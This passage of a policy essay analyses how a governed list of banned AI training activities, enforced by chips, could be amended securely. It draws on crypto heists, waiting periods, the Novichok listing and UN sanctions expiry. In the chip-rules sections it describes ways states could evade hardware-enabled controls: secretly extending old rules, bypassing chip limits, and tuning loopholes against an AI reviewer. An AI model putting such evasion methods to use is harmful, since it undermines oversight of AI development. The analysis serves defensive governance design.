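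Root-zone ceremonies have taken place since 2010, which is good evidence that widely separated keyholders can do routine work together for many years. The ceremonies are much weaker evidence that keyholders can handle disputed amendments, because the officers mostly confirm that everyone has followed a known procedure and don't have to decide whether a new kind of AI training is dangerous.

### Ronin, Bybit and Binance

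Cryptocurrency is a harsher test of shared keys, since thieves can sell what they take. In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a system that moved money between blockchains for players of the game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal required five of nine keys. If each key had the 10% risk of theft used in the example, a thief would have had about a 0.09% chance of getting enough keys.

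But one company, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine keys. The Axie DAO, a group connected to the game, controlled another. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a rush of users, and nobody revoked the permission when the arrangement ended in December. Anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore obtain all five signatures. If Sky Mavis had a 10% chance of a serious break-in, the risk of theft was also 10%, more than a hundred times what it would have been with nine independent keyholders who each had that same chance. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

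The number of governments holding keys, like the number of keys, can overstate how many independent parties must approve an amendment to the threat list. If one country supplied the computers and staff for four of its allies, a five-of-nine rule would offer little protection against a spy inside that country's agency, who might be able to use all five keys.

Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 without stealing its signers' keys. They tampered with the web page the signers used to review transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the data the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. Extra signers would have helped only if they had checked the transaction some other way. An approver of a threat list might likewise believe they were correcting a spelling mistake while signing a file that replaced all the approvers.

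A still larger theft hit Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The breach affected about $6.3 billion (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026, *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists*), about four times what Bybit lost. Binance found no sign that anyone had exposed its private keys (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Estimates $6.3 Billion Loss After Unauthorized Withdrawal Requests*). The attacker sent unauthorized requests, and Binance's own systems signed them (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*).

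Binance blamed North Korean hackers for the theft, and North Korea denied responsibility. According to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, the company traced the campaign back to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software. Its security team detected the software and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned a lot about the engineer and his colleagues. They later compromised several employees' devices, using fake job interviews among other methods. An agency that maintains a threat list should expect an adversary to be as patient, since its staff can also be targeted through their colleagues and job searches.

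An exchange has to approve withdrawals quickly, so it lets machines sign many of them. Amendments to a threat list would be much rarer, and a person could read every one. Each approver should get the file independently, compare it with the current list using their own software, and compute the hash on a machine that the other approvers don't use. This would guard against a false display, but not against a mistaken expert whom all the approvers trusted.

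Binance and its partners froze about $3 billion of the affected assets. Removing a bad entry from a threat list may not undo the harm as easily. If a false amendment allowed a dangerous training run to finish, people could restore the old rule, but the model would still exist.

### Replacing holders and refreshing keys

Holders die, change jobs and lose their keys, so a system that lasts for decades has to replace them. Regular checks make a strict rule much more practical. In the table, a four-of-five list freezes 8.1% of the time because losses accumulate over ten years. If the holders instead prove every year that they still have their keys, and replace any that are missing, the list freezes only if two of them lose their keys in the same year. The chance of that happening at some point in the ten years is about 1.1%.

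If replacing a holder under a five-of-five rule also takes five signatures, losing one holder would leave the other four unable to approve a replacement, even if an annual check detected the loss.

Replacing key holders gives an adversary another opportunity. IANA replaced an officer at its eastern facility in November 2025. Under its policy, the operator's security staff keep the list of officers and arrange handovers. That seems reasonable for a technical service that most people want to work, but in a civilizational defense, an adversary would gain a lot by capturing the office that keeps the list. Removing a departing holder's access is as important as choosing a successor, as Ronin's forgotten permission showed.

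An adversary could also accumulate stolen keys over time, copying one this year and another three years later, and the holders may not know. In 1995 Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published a defense in which the holders regularly change their shares without changing the secret.

In the earlier example, the shares lay on the line 7 + 4x. To refresh them, the holders add the values of a random line that starts at zero, such as 5x. The shares become 16, 25, 34, 43 and 52, which lie on 7 + 9x. This line still starts at 7. But if a thief has the first holder's old share, 11, and the second holder's new one, 25, the line through them starts at -3 instead of 7.

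If the holders refreshed their shares every year, the thief would need to copy three of the five in the same year. The ten-year risk would fall from 0.86% to about 0.01%, ignoring causes that could expose several shares at once. But the holders must delete their old shares, and a thief who still has access to a holder's computer can copy the new one.

Approvers with separate keys have to replace them instead, which means updating every chip to trust the new public keys. Any chip that misses the update will keep trusting the old ones. IANA faced this problem with the internet's root zone. It planned to replace the original 2010 key in October 2017 but waited another year because evidence suggested that some network operators' systems were not ready to trust the new one.

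### When the mathematics gets old

If every holder uses the same signature algorithm, anyone who breaks it can forge all of their signatures. Wang and colleagues are confident that this won't happen. They argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every possible key. They calculate that 8 billion people, each with a powerful processor, would need about 6 × 10^47 years to try every 256-bit key.

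But an attacker doesn't have to try every key if there is a mathematical shortcut. RSA, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues recommend, is secure only if factoring the product of two large primes is difficult, and nobody has proved that it is. A large enough quantum computer could factor the product quickly, and could also break the two elliptic-curve methods on their list. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures instead, partly because AI might speed up the development of quantum computers.

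Ordinary computers can break RSA too if the keys are short enough. Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. An attacker can share part of the work across a batch of keys of the same length, which reduces the computation needed to break each one. If an adversary can break nine keys with little more computation than it takes to break one, dividing authority among nine holders adds much less security than it appears to.

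Cryptographers have long considered 1024-bit keys too short, but old keys tend to stay in use. The key for the root zone's routine signatures was 1024 bits long until 2016. IANA now requires 2048 bits for its main key, which it expects to use for about five years.

The approvers have to change signature algorithms before anyone breaks the old one. A chip can check signatures only with the old algorithm until it installs the update that introduces the new one. If an adversary can already forge the old signatures, the chip can't distinguish the approvers' update from the adversary's. AI chips have an advantage because designers could introduce new algorithms with new hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a new generation of chips makes the previous one useless for the most advanced training within about four years. A network of pathogen sensors might stay in service much longer.

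The approvers could also use different signature algorithms. In 2024 NIST published standards for two kinds of quantum-resistant signature, one based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on hash functions. Under a four-of-five rule, three approvers could use lattices and two could use hashes, so an attacker who broke one method would get at most three of the four keys needed. But if somebody broke the lattice method and the approvers stopped trusting it, only two good keys would remain, too few to amend the list.

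The list would be safer if every approver signed with both methods and the chip required both signatures. An adversary would then have to break both methods, and if one failed, the other would protect the list while the approvers replaced the broken one. However, this would add code to the part of the chip that checks signatures, where a single mistake could let an adversary get past all five approvers.

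## Waiting periods and public notice

An adversary with enough votes or stolen keys can approve a bad amendment in seconds. If the amendment can't take effect for 60 days and anyone can read it in the meantime, others have a chance to notice what it does and organise against it. The delay may also outlast a majority that the adversary can hold together only briefly.

### How long a bad change stays hidden

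Suppose somebody slips a weaker definition of "training run" into a long technical amendment, and readers notice such changes at a rate of r per day. The chance that this one goes unnoticed for T days is

exp(-rT),

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If readers take 20 days on average to notice, r is 1/20.

| Waiting period | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 70% |
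| 30 days | 22% |
| 60 days | 5% |
| 90 days | 1% |

These figures measure safety only if someone who notices a bad change can still stop it. Before NIST approved Dual EC, members of the committee preparing a parallel standard knew that the algorithm could contain a back door, and NIST approved it anyway. If warnings stop a bad change only half the time, it has a 52% chance of surviving a 60-day wait, and no wait can bring that below 50%.

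Stopping a change also takes time. If a delegate needs 14 days to convince her government and arrange a vote, a 30-day wait leaves readers only 16 days to spot the problem, and the chance of failure rises from 22% to 45%.

In the model, every bad change is also equally easy to spot. Suppose instead that nine in ten bad changes take readers 10 days on average to spot, and the rest take 110 days on average. The overall average is still 20 days, but an adversary would try to write the kind that is harder to spot, which has a 58% chance of going unnoticed for 60 days.

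Since only the product of r and T matters, doubling the rate at which readers notice problems does as much good as doubling the wait, without delaying honest proposals. A long wait does little good if the only notice is a sentence deep in a long annex. Officials could publish each amendment beside the old text, with every difference marked, and pay a reward to anyone who finds a hidden effect.

The machines that enforce a threat list could also enforce public notice. A chip could reject any new list until several independent record-keepers had signed statements that the file had been on a public log for 60 days. This would make it much harder for dishonest approvers to secretly give one favored data center a lenient list.

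### What the delay costs

The T-day waiting period also delays the response to a real new threat. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and lowering a limit is delayed by 60 days, a training run at the old limit can, by the end of the delay, do what would have taken 34% more operations at the start. Officials can mostly avoid this problem by proposing routine cuts two months earlier, but they can't do that for a sudden discovery.

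It is possible to estimate the best compromise. Suppose that one proposal in ten is a hidden weakening, and that letting it through does as much harm as delaying a good amendment by 1,000 days. If p is the share of bad proposals and h is the harm of each one in days of delay, the best wait is

T = (1/r) ln(rph / (1 - p)).

If readers take 20 days on average to notice a bad amendment, the best wait is about 34 days. If a bad amendment did ten times as much harm, the best wait would be about 80 days. If readers took 10 days on average, the best wait would fall from 34 days to 24, and even with that shorter wait, a bad amendment would be half as likely to get through unnoticed.

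These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every day of delay does the same harm. That assumption is badly wrong for an engineered pathogen already spreading. A single fixed wait will therefore be too short for some amendments and too long for others.

### Sweden's election between two votes

*The Instrument of Government* (2024), the central text of Sweden's constitution, requires the Riksdag, the country's parliament, to approve the same amendment twice, with an election in between. The proposal must also reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, although five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution can waive this minimum. The Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026) explains that the aim is to protect democracy and leave time for reflection.

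The Riksdag's two decisions on an amendment must have identical wording, so nobody can add a loophole after the public has read the text. The Riksdag also can't keep two conflicting amendments pending at once. Without that rule, an adversary could propose several versions, and opponents wouldn't know which one to fight.

People who notice a problem with a pending amendment can also act on it through a referendum. A tenth of the members can propose one, and if a third agree, the country votes on the amendment on election day. The amendment fails if most of those voting in the referendum reject it and the votes against it exceed half of the valid votes in the election.

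The election makes it harder to exploit a temporary majority. A faction that won an unusual vote, or bribed enough members, would also need a majority in the new parliament. But voters choose parties for many reasons, and few would change their vote over the definition of a training run. A second vote also does little against an adversary with permanent influence.

A constitutional amendment in Sweden can take effect more than seven months after the first vote on it. On 20 May 2026 the Riksdag voted to allow legal limits on freedom of association for groups that commit serious crimes for profit. It voted again on 11 November, after the election, and the amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The amendment only permits such limits, so the Riksdag also needs to pass an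 ordinary law to impose them.

Sweden is nevertheless making its constitution harder to amend. The current rule requires no special majority at either vote. From 1 April 2027, an amendment will need at least half of all members at the first vote and two thirds at the second, as the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) reports. The Sweden Democrats voted against the change, but at least 243 of the 349 members supported it in the final vote, enough to meet the new two-thirds requirement.

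In its bill, the Swedish Government also proposed that the first vote should normally come at least four months before election day. The May vote on criminal associations would have missed that deadline by about a week. This part of the reform addresses a real weakness, because a first vote just before an election leaves the public little time to understand the amendment before choosing the parliament that will decide on it.

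### Finland lets a larger majority skip the wait

Finland's ordinary procedure is similar. Section 73 of its constitution (available in English on Finlex, the country's official legal database) lets a simple majority leave an amendment pending until after the next election. The new parliament can then pass it by two thirds of the votes cast, without changing its substance. But if five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent, the existing parliament can pass it immediately by the same two-thirds majority.

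Finland's parliament has 200 members, and the Speaker doesn't vote. If everyone else does, 34 members can force an amendment to wait, but defeating it takes 67.

In 2018 the Finnish parliament used the urgent route to loosen the constitution's protection of private communications. This let it pass new intelligence laws before the April 2019 election. The ordinary route would have made it wait until after the election.

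A ten-member council could adopt a similar rule for a threat list, requiring seven votes to pass a change after 60 days and nine to pass it immediately. If each member independently judges one proposal in five wrongly, a warranted change has a 38% chance of passing immediately, a 50% chance of passing after the wait and a 12% chance of failing. A harmful change has about a four-in-a-million chance of passing immediately. An adversary with two votes could delay an urgent amendment by 60 days, but would need four to block it.

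The true risk is much higher, because after an attack all ten governments might read the same faulty intelligence report. Large majorities are easiest to assemble when people are frightened and least likely to read carefully. A council that uses an urgent route should still publish the text and keep reviewing it after it takes effect. The council could also limit the route to temporary emergency listings.

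### Ninety days to object: the Novichok case

The Chemical Weapons Convention has something very close to a threat list. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, and Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled, includes the nerve agents sarin and VX. The treaty's other provisions are very hard to amend, since a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out an easier procedure for the annex:

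1. Any member country can propose a change. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it.
3. All members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes final.
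4. If anybody objects, the full Conference of members decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the OPCW's head notifies the members, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

One objection can therefore delay a change but not block it. If the Conference can't reach consensus on such a matter, two thirds of the members voting can decide it.

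The members first used this procedure to add chemicals after a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The poison was one of the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed and the annex did not list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A woman died that summer after a separate exposure to the poison.

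Most of the dates are from the decisions in *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023). The date of Russia's objection is from *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (CWC Coalition, 2019).

| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of chemicals | 0 |
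| 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's head evaluates the proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the proposal | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The OPCW's head notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 600 |

The OPCW and the Council each used nearly all the time they were allowed, and Russia objected on the 85th day of the 90-day objection period. Without an objection, the change could have taken effect after about 360 days, so the objection added roughly eight months.

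Russia had also proposed five families of chemicals. Many members accepted four but doubted that the fifth met the criteria, and the Council did not adopt the proposal. Burundi objected to that outcome on the same day that Russia objected to the outcome of the proposal from the three Western sponsors. After talks with those sponsors, Russia revised its proposal in September 2019. The Conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus.

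The delay probably improved the result. The final list covered more chemicals, the members had corrected a disputed entry, and Russia had joined the consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position after other states accepted its alternative proposal. But the objection period can also help an adversary. Russia, which Britain held responsible for the attack, could delay the response for months and bargain over what else went on the list.

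Waiting did less harm here than it might elsewhere, because the treaty already banned using any toxic chemical to harm people, listed or not. Listing a chemical adds controls, as the CWC Coalition explains. Countries have to declare facilities that make it, accept inspections and report transfers. A ban on AI training above a fixed number of operations has no general prohibition behind it, so a dangerous run below the limit is legal until somebody amends the ban. Adding a general prohibition on knowingly building a catastrophic system would make delays less harmful, though officials could stretch a general rule more easily than a number.

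The last 180 days, which began after the members had decided, gave governments time to update their laws and facilities time to prepare. The objection period had already given members time to notice a bad change. Even after the 180 days, the first declarations covering the new chemicals weren't due until 2 October 2020, nearly four months after the change took effect, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

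Adversaries can also prepare during the waiting period. If a council announced that the training limit would fall in 180 days, some developers would hurry to start runs that were about to become illegal. The council could prevent this by forbidding new runs above the lower limit as soon as it approved the change, and allowing the 180 days only for winding down existing projects.

### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

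The cryptocurrency project Beanstalk showed how little a short wait can achieve. Beanstalk issued a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited assets received voting power over the software that controlled everyone's money. Amendments normally took longer, but an emergency route let a two-thirds vote put one into effect after 24 hours, according to Halborn's *Explained*.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted two amendments, one to transfer the project's assets to themselves and another to send some money to a Ukrainian donation address. The proposals were public for a day and appeared to have little support. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction or the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. The lender requires no collateral because it can't lose the money through a default.

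In one transaction, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, deposited it to obtain more than two thirds of the votes, approved the amendment, took the assets and repaid the loan. The software followed its rules exactly. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*.

If readers took 20 days on average to notice a bad proposal, a one-day wait would leave a 95% chance that nobody noticed it in time. Beanstalk also put its delay in the wrong place, giving the public a day to read the proposal before it had enough votes but no time afterward. Someone who saw it might reasonably have ignored it because hardly anyone supported it. A second delay, between the vote and the transfer, would have given people time to see that a stranger had suddenly acquired two thirds of the votes, but it would have helped only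 if somebody had the power to cancel the transfer.

Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that Beanstalk's emergency function measured each voter's power when it ran instead of at a fixed earlier time. The simplest repair would have been to count only the votes people held before the proposal appeared. The flash loan would then have been useless, because the attacker had to repay it in the same transaction that created it.

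The cutoff needs to come before the proposal. If a council announces that it will count members as of next Tuesday, an adversary can gather votes for Tuesday and give them up on Wednesday. An early cutoff doesn't stop an adversary who writes the proposal, since they could borrow votes through an ordinary loan, wait for the cutoff and then publish. Borrowing $1 billion for 30 days at 10% a year would cost about $8 million, far less than the Beanstalk attacker's profit. However, an ordinary lender would probably demand collateral, which the attacker might not have. Requiring people to hold votes for several months before they count would make borrowing them more expensive.

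A rich government might influence votes on a threat list in less obvious ways, such as paying a poor country's overdue fees so that it can vote, or persuading a friendly country to join just before an important meeting. Countries can also gain the right to vote during a meeting, as happened at the International Whaling Commission in 2024. A council could avoid disputes over such changes by fixing the list of voters before anyone submits a proposal, although honest newcomers would then have to wait to vote. Similarly, a newly appointed keyholder shouldn't be able to approve an amendment that was already pending.

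Beanstalk had hired a security firm, Omniscia, to audit its software, but Omniscia said it finished before the weakness existed. The developers disputed Omniscia's account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Either way, an audit of an amendment procedure covers only the version the auditors saw, so auditors have to repeat it whenever the procedure changes.

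### When AI makes both sides faster

AI could make waiting periods much more effective by reading every draft as soon as it appears and checking which of thousands of possible activities it would make legal. If that cut the average time to notice a problem from 20 days to two, a six-day wait would be as likely to expose a bad change as a 60-day wait without AI. But governments would still have to act on the warning, and if they needed 14 days to do so, a six-day wait would end before they could stop the change.

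Adversaries can use the same tools. Someone with access to a council's AI reviewer could privately submit thousands of drafts, rewording them until it found nothing wrong, and publish only the last one. Only other readers could then catch the flaw during the waiting period. An adversary could also use AI to produce many plausible amendments. If ten arrived together and reviewers divided their attention equally, the average time to notice the bad one might rise from 20 days to 200, and the chance that nobody noticed it within 60 days would rise from 5% to 74%. Limiting how many amendments can be pending at once would help, but an adversary could then block a necessary amendment by filling every place with trivial ones.

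A threat can develop during the waiting period. A developer with 1,600 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a week, enough to finish eight training runs of that size one after another during a 60-day wait to ban a new kind of training. If a council took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention took to list Novichoks, and training methods kept improving sixfold a year, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability would fall about nineteenfold before the amendment took effect.

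These dangers mostly concern additions, which is a good reason to let removals wait longer. A council could shorten the wait for additions as its reviewers got faster, provided it measured how quickly they found planted errors and how quickly governments responded. Because an adversary would benefit from shortening the wait too early, any proposal to cut a 60-day wait to six days should wait the full 60 days.

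## Expiry dates and what happens when reviewers disagree

When a waiting period ends, the people who must approve a change to the threat list may still disagree about it. What happens to the list then depends on the fallback rule, which applies when reviewers don't agree or when an earlier rule has expired. Every amendment procedure has a fallback, even if nobody wrote it down. An adversary who prefers the fallback to any likely compromise can get it just by refusing to agree.

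### Four fallback rules

When reviewers disagree, the old list most often stays in force, as it has at the International Whaling Commission. Drafters could instead let the list lapse, which would make everything on it legal. They could also have a stricter baseline apply until people agree on something better, or require the whole activity to stop.

The United States lost a threat list in 2023 when the law behind it expired. Under that law, the Department of Homeland Security required sites with large enough stocks of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals to report them, and the riskiest sites had to protect them from terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul objected when his colleagues tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent. The Senate left for its summer break, and the program's authority ended on 28 July.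 With little Senate time left for a regular vote, one senator's objection was enough to end a program that would have taken a majority in both houses to repeal.

A stoppage gives bargaining power to the side that minds it least. When the US Congress fails to pass a budget, many federal agencies have to close, so a party that minds the closure less than its opponents do can demand concessions. Spain's constitution automatically extends the previous year's budget when a new one isn't passed, so a party there has much less to threaten.

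In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal worked out how much a proposer can gain from a fallback that voters dislike. Suppose one delegate's vote will decide whether a council passes a new limit on AI training. She thinks the limit should be 10^23 operations and judges any other limit by how many powers of ten it is from that number. An adversary who wants a loose limit makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and she accepts if it is no worse than the fallback.

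| If nobody agrees | Who gains from deadlock | Loosest limit the delegate would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit of 10^24 stays | Anyone who benefits as the limit goes out of date | 10^24 |
| The list lapses, and developers train with up to 10^27 | Anyone who wants no limit | 10^27 |
| A stricter baseline of 10^22 applies | Anyone who wants tighter limits | 10^24 |
| All training stops, which she considers as bad as a limit of 10^26 | Anyone who needs AI less than the others do, or can secretly evade the rule | 10^26 |

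The delegate would accept a far looser limit than she wants in order to avoid either a lapse or a shutdown. A harsh fallback can therefore weaken a list, even though it looks safest. The adversary gains least when the fallback is close to what honest members want. Romer and Rosenthal later found a similar pattern in Oregon, where school districts tended to spend more if rejecting the budget would have left too little money to open the schools. Their model gives the proposer a lot of power, though, and a delegate who could make a counteroffer would do better.

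### The panel that monitored North Korea

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and gave them no end date. In 2009 it set up a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the panel's mandate had to be renewed about once a year. A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. Any one of the five could therefore end the panel by vetoing its renewal, but could also keep the sanctions in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them.

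For 14 years, the Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it again, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The mandate expired on 30 April, but the sanctions remained in force.

Russia's delegate said the sanctions had failed to achieve their aims and were a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. He accused the panel of printing biased information and relying on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American delegate said Russia cast the veto because in the previous year the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Several members accused Russia of getting weapons from North Korea for its war in Ukraine, and South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to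 avoid getting caught.

The timing makes the American explanation convincing. But Russia's complaint wasn't new. It had called for a gradual review of the sanctions in 2018, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The complaint also has some merit, because a sanction with no end date can outlive its purpose if a single permanent member wants to keep it. China's delegate objected that sanctions should not be "set in stone".

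South Korea's delegate said that Russia had wanted a one-year expiry date on all the sanctions as part of any deal to renew the panel. This would have helped North Korea much more than the end of the panel, because Russia could then have ended every sanction a year later with one veto. The resolution's supporters didn't include the expiry date, but they agreed to keep the panel's midterm report confidential and to link the panel's renewal to wider discussions about the sanctions. An adversary might offer a similar bargain over a threat list, agreeing to fund the list's inspectors if the list gets an expiry date. All the entries would stay on the list at first, but the adversary could later let them expire by doing nothing.

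The Council had already written a fallback that worked the other way when it agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. If a country in the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia couldn't protect Iran on its own. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China declared this invalid, and a fallback has little effect in countries that refuse to recognize it.

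### What replaced the panel

In October 2024, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do much of the UN panel's work, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They include the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the team as a voluntary collective. Unlike the UN panel, the team has no experts from Russia or China.

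The team still produces detailed evidence. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working abroad, although UN members were supposed to send all such workers home by 2019. Their labor earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, which helps pay for its weapons programs. The team draws on public sources and its members' own information, and warned 35 countries about its findings before publishing them.

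Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina acted on its October 2025 report about North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false identities, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). Argentina froze assets, for example, and Pakistan opened a legal case against an alleged forger.

These four countries can't solve most of the problem, because by MSMT's estimates about 98% of the workers are in China and Russia. Around 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026, and the team accuses Russia of using student visas to disguise workers as students. Not all of this can be blamed on the loss of the panel, since the 2019 deadline passed while the panel was still at work. But the panel reported twice a year, and the new team didn't publish its first report of 2026 until September.

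The new team is also easier to dismiss as partisan. North Korea called it a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea would probably reject any monitor, so its opinion is weak evidence, but a neutral government might also hesitate to act on accusations from 11 mostly allied countries. The team's members and their partners rely partly on their own penalties instead. In October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union issued a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

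Meanwhile, the UN still maintains its list. A UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) announced a change to one entry on 13 November 2026. But the committee in charge of the list had no chair when Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) came out, and Security Council Report was still waiting for an appointment in August.

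A threat list with no expiry date can therefore become much less effective if the inspectors' mandate has one. It would be safer to let the inspectors continue until the council votes to stop them, but a member who liked the inspectors' bias could then veto any attempt to close a captured or useless inspectorate. The council could reduce this risk by giving individual inspectors fixed terms while the inspectorate continued.

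### Chip rules that last three months

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose expiry dates to stop owners of self-enforcing AI chips from keeping old rules. Each set of rules would state how long it lasts, perhaps three months, and the chip would track the time with a built-in clock. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began changing so fast that the rules needed more frequent updates.

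Without expiry dates, the approvers could ask chip owners to prove which rules the chips were using and threaten to retaliate against anyone who fell behind. But if chips can't return to an older version of the rules after updating, a state could wait until everyone else had updated and, for a while, be the only one able to break the new rules.

Expiry dates create a different danger. In the basic design, all the approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign any new rules. If they can't agree before the old rules expire, every chip locks down. Three-month rules need 40 renewals in ten years. If each renewal had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one lockdown in that time would be 33%.

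Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old rules without changing them. A veto could then block changes to the list, but a single approver couldn't shut down the world's AI chips to get their way. The hard part is choosing how many signatures an extension should need.

If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, any approver can cheat. Suppose all three approvers agree to lower the training limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23. One of them could publicly sign the new rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for a few of its own data centers. The chips there would have no way to detect that newer rules existed.

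If an extension needs two of the three signatures, no approver can cheat without another's help. But any two approvers can refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third. The resulting lockdown would stop their own chips too, which should deter them unless they depended less on AI than the third approver or had found a way around the lock. They might also sign an extension and share it only with each other, so that only the third approver's chips stopped.

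If an extension needs e signatures from n approvers, e of them can secretly extend the old rules, and n - e + 1 can force a lockdown. With three approvers, these two numbers add up to four, so they can't both be large. With nine approvers and a five-signature rule, either abuse would take five approvers. But all nine would still have to agree to any new rules, and a larger group is likely to include someone who tolerates more risk.

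Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome the power to cause a lockdown, because approvers could use it to demand better safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits. That power would be just as useful for demanding weaker rules, and a government that cares little about safety may be more willing to risk a lockdown.

They suggest two other remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they were running and block any return to an old one. This works only for chips that inspectors can reach, and a government could claim that some had gone missing in transit when it had moved them to a secret data center. Signing devices that won't produce conflicting signatures would address the problem more directly, but engineers still have to work out how they would work.

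### When one state has escaped the rules

An approver that has secretly learned to bypass the limits on its own chips gains the most from deadlock. It could refuse to extend the current rules, which would lock everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Letting a majority extend the rules would prevent this, as long as enough of the others signed.

It wouldn't stop the same state from blocking new rules. The others might discover the flaw and want to repair it, or want to loosen their own limits to keep up. Either change would need the cheat's signature. Extending the old rules would keep the honest states' chips running, but those states would remain under restrictions that the cheat had escaped. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make this kind of agreement unacceptable to many important states.

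The approvers could let a large majority approve repairs that didn't change the list. But someone would have to decide what counted as a repair, and an adversary could hide a new rule inside one.

The chips could instead report what they are doing without blocking anything. If one state broke the limits, the others could abandon them immediately, without waiting for that state's signature. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable, because the first state to break it would gain a smaller lead. But if the agreement failed, no limits would remain, and a false accusation could start a race nobody wanted. Chips that enforce the rules would at least prevent a sudden collapse. The choice depends partly on whether governments think a state is more likely to defeat the chips secretly or to panic and leave the agreement.

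### A baseline instead of a lockdown

A chip whose rules had expired could switch to a permanent baseline instead of locking down. The baseline would be stricter than the normal rules, but it would allow any computation on a small enough group of chips with slow enough connections to other chips. It could also allow some uses that the approvers had accepted, such as running a model they considered safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later set of rules could take these uses away.

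Suppose a hospital uses an approved model to read scans. A lockdown would switch the model off, and the hospital's government might accept almost any demand to get it back. Under the baseline, the hospital could keep using the model while developers lost the ability to train new frontier models. The approvers would have more time to negotiate and less reason to give in. A state might agree to let a supermajority set the normal rules, since it could fall back on the baseline if it disliked them.

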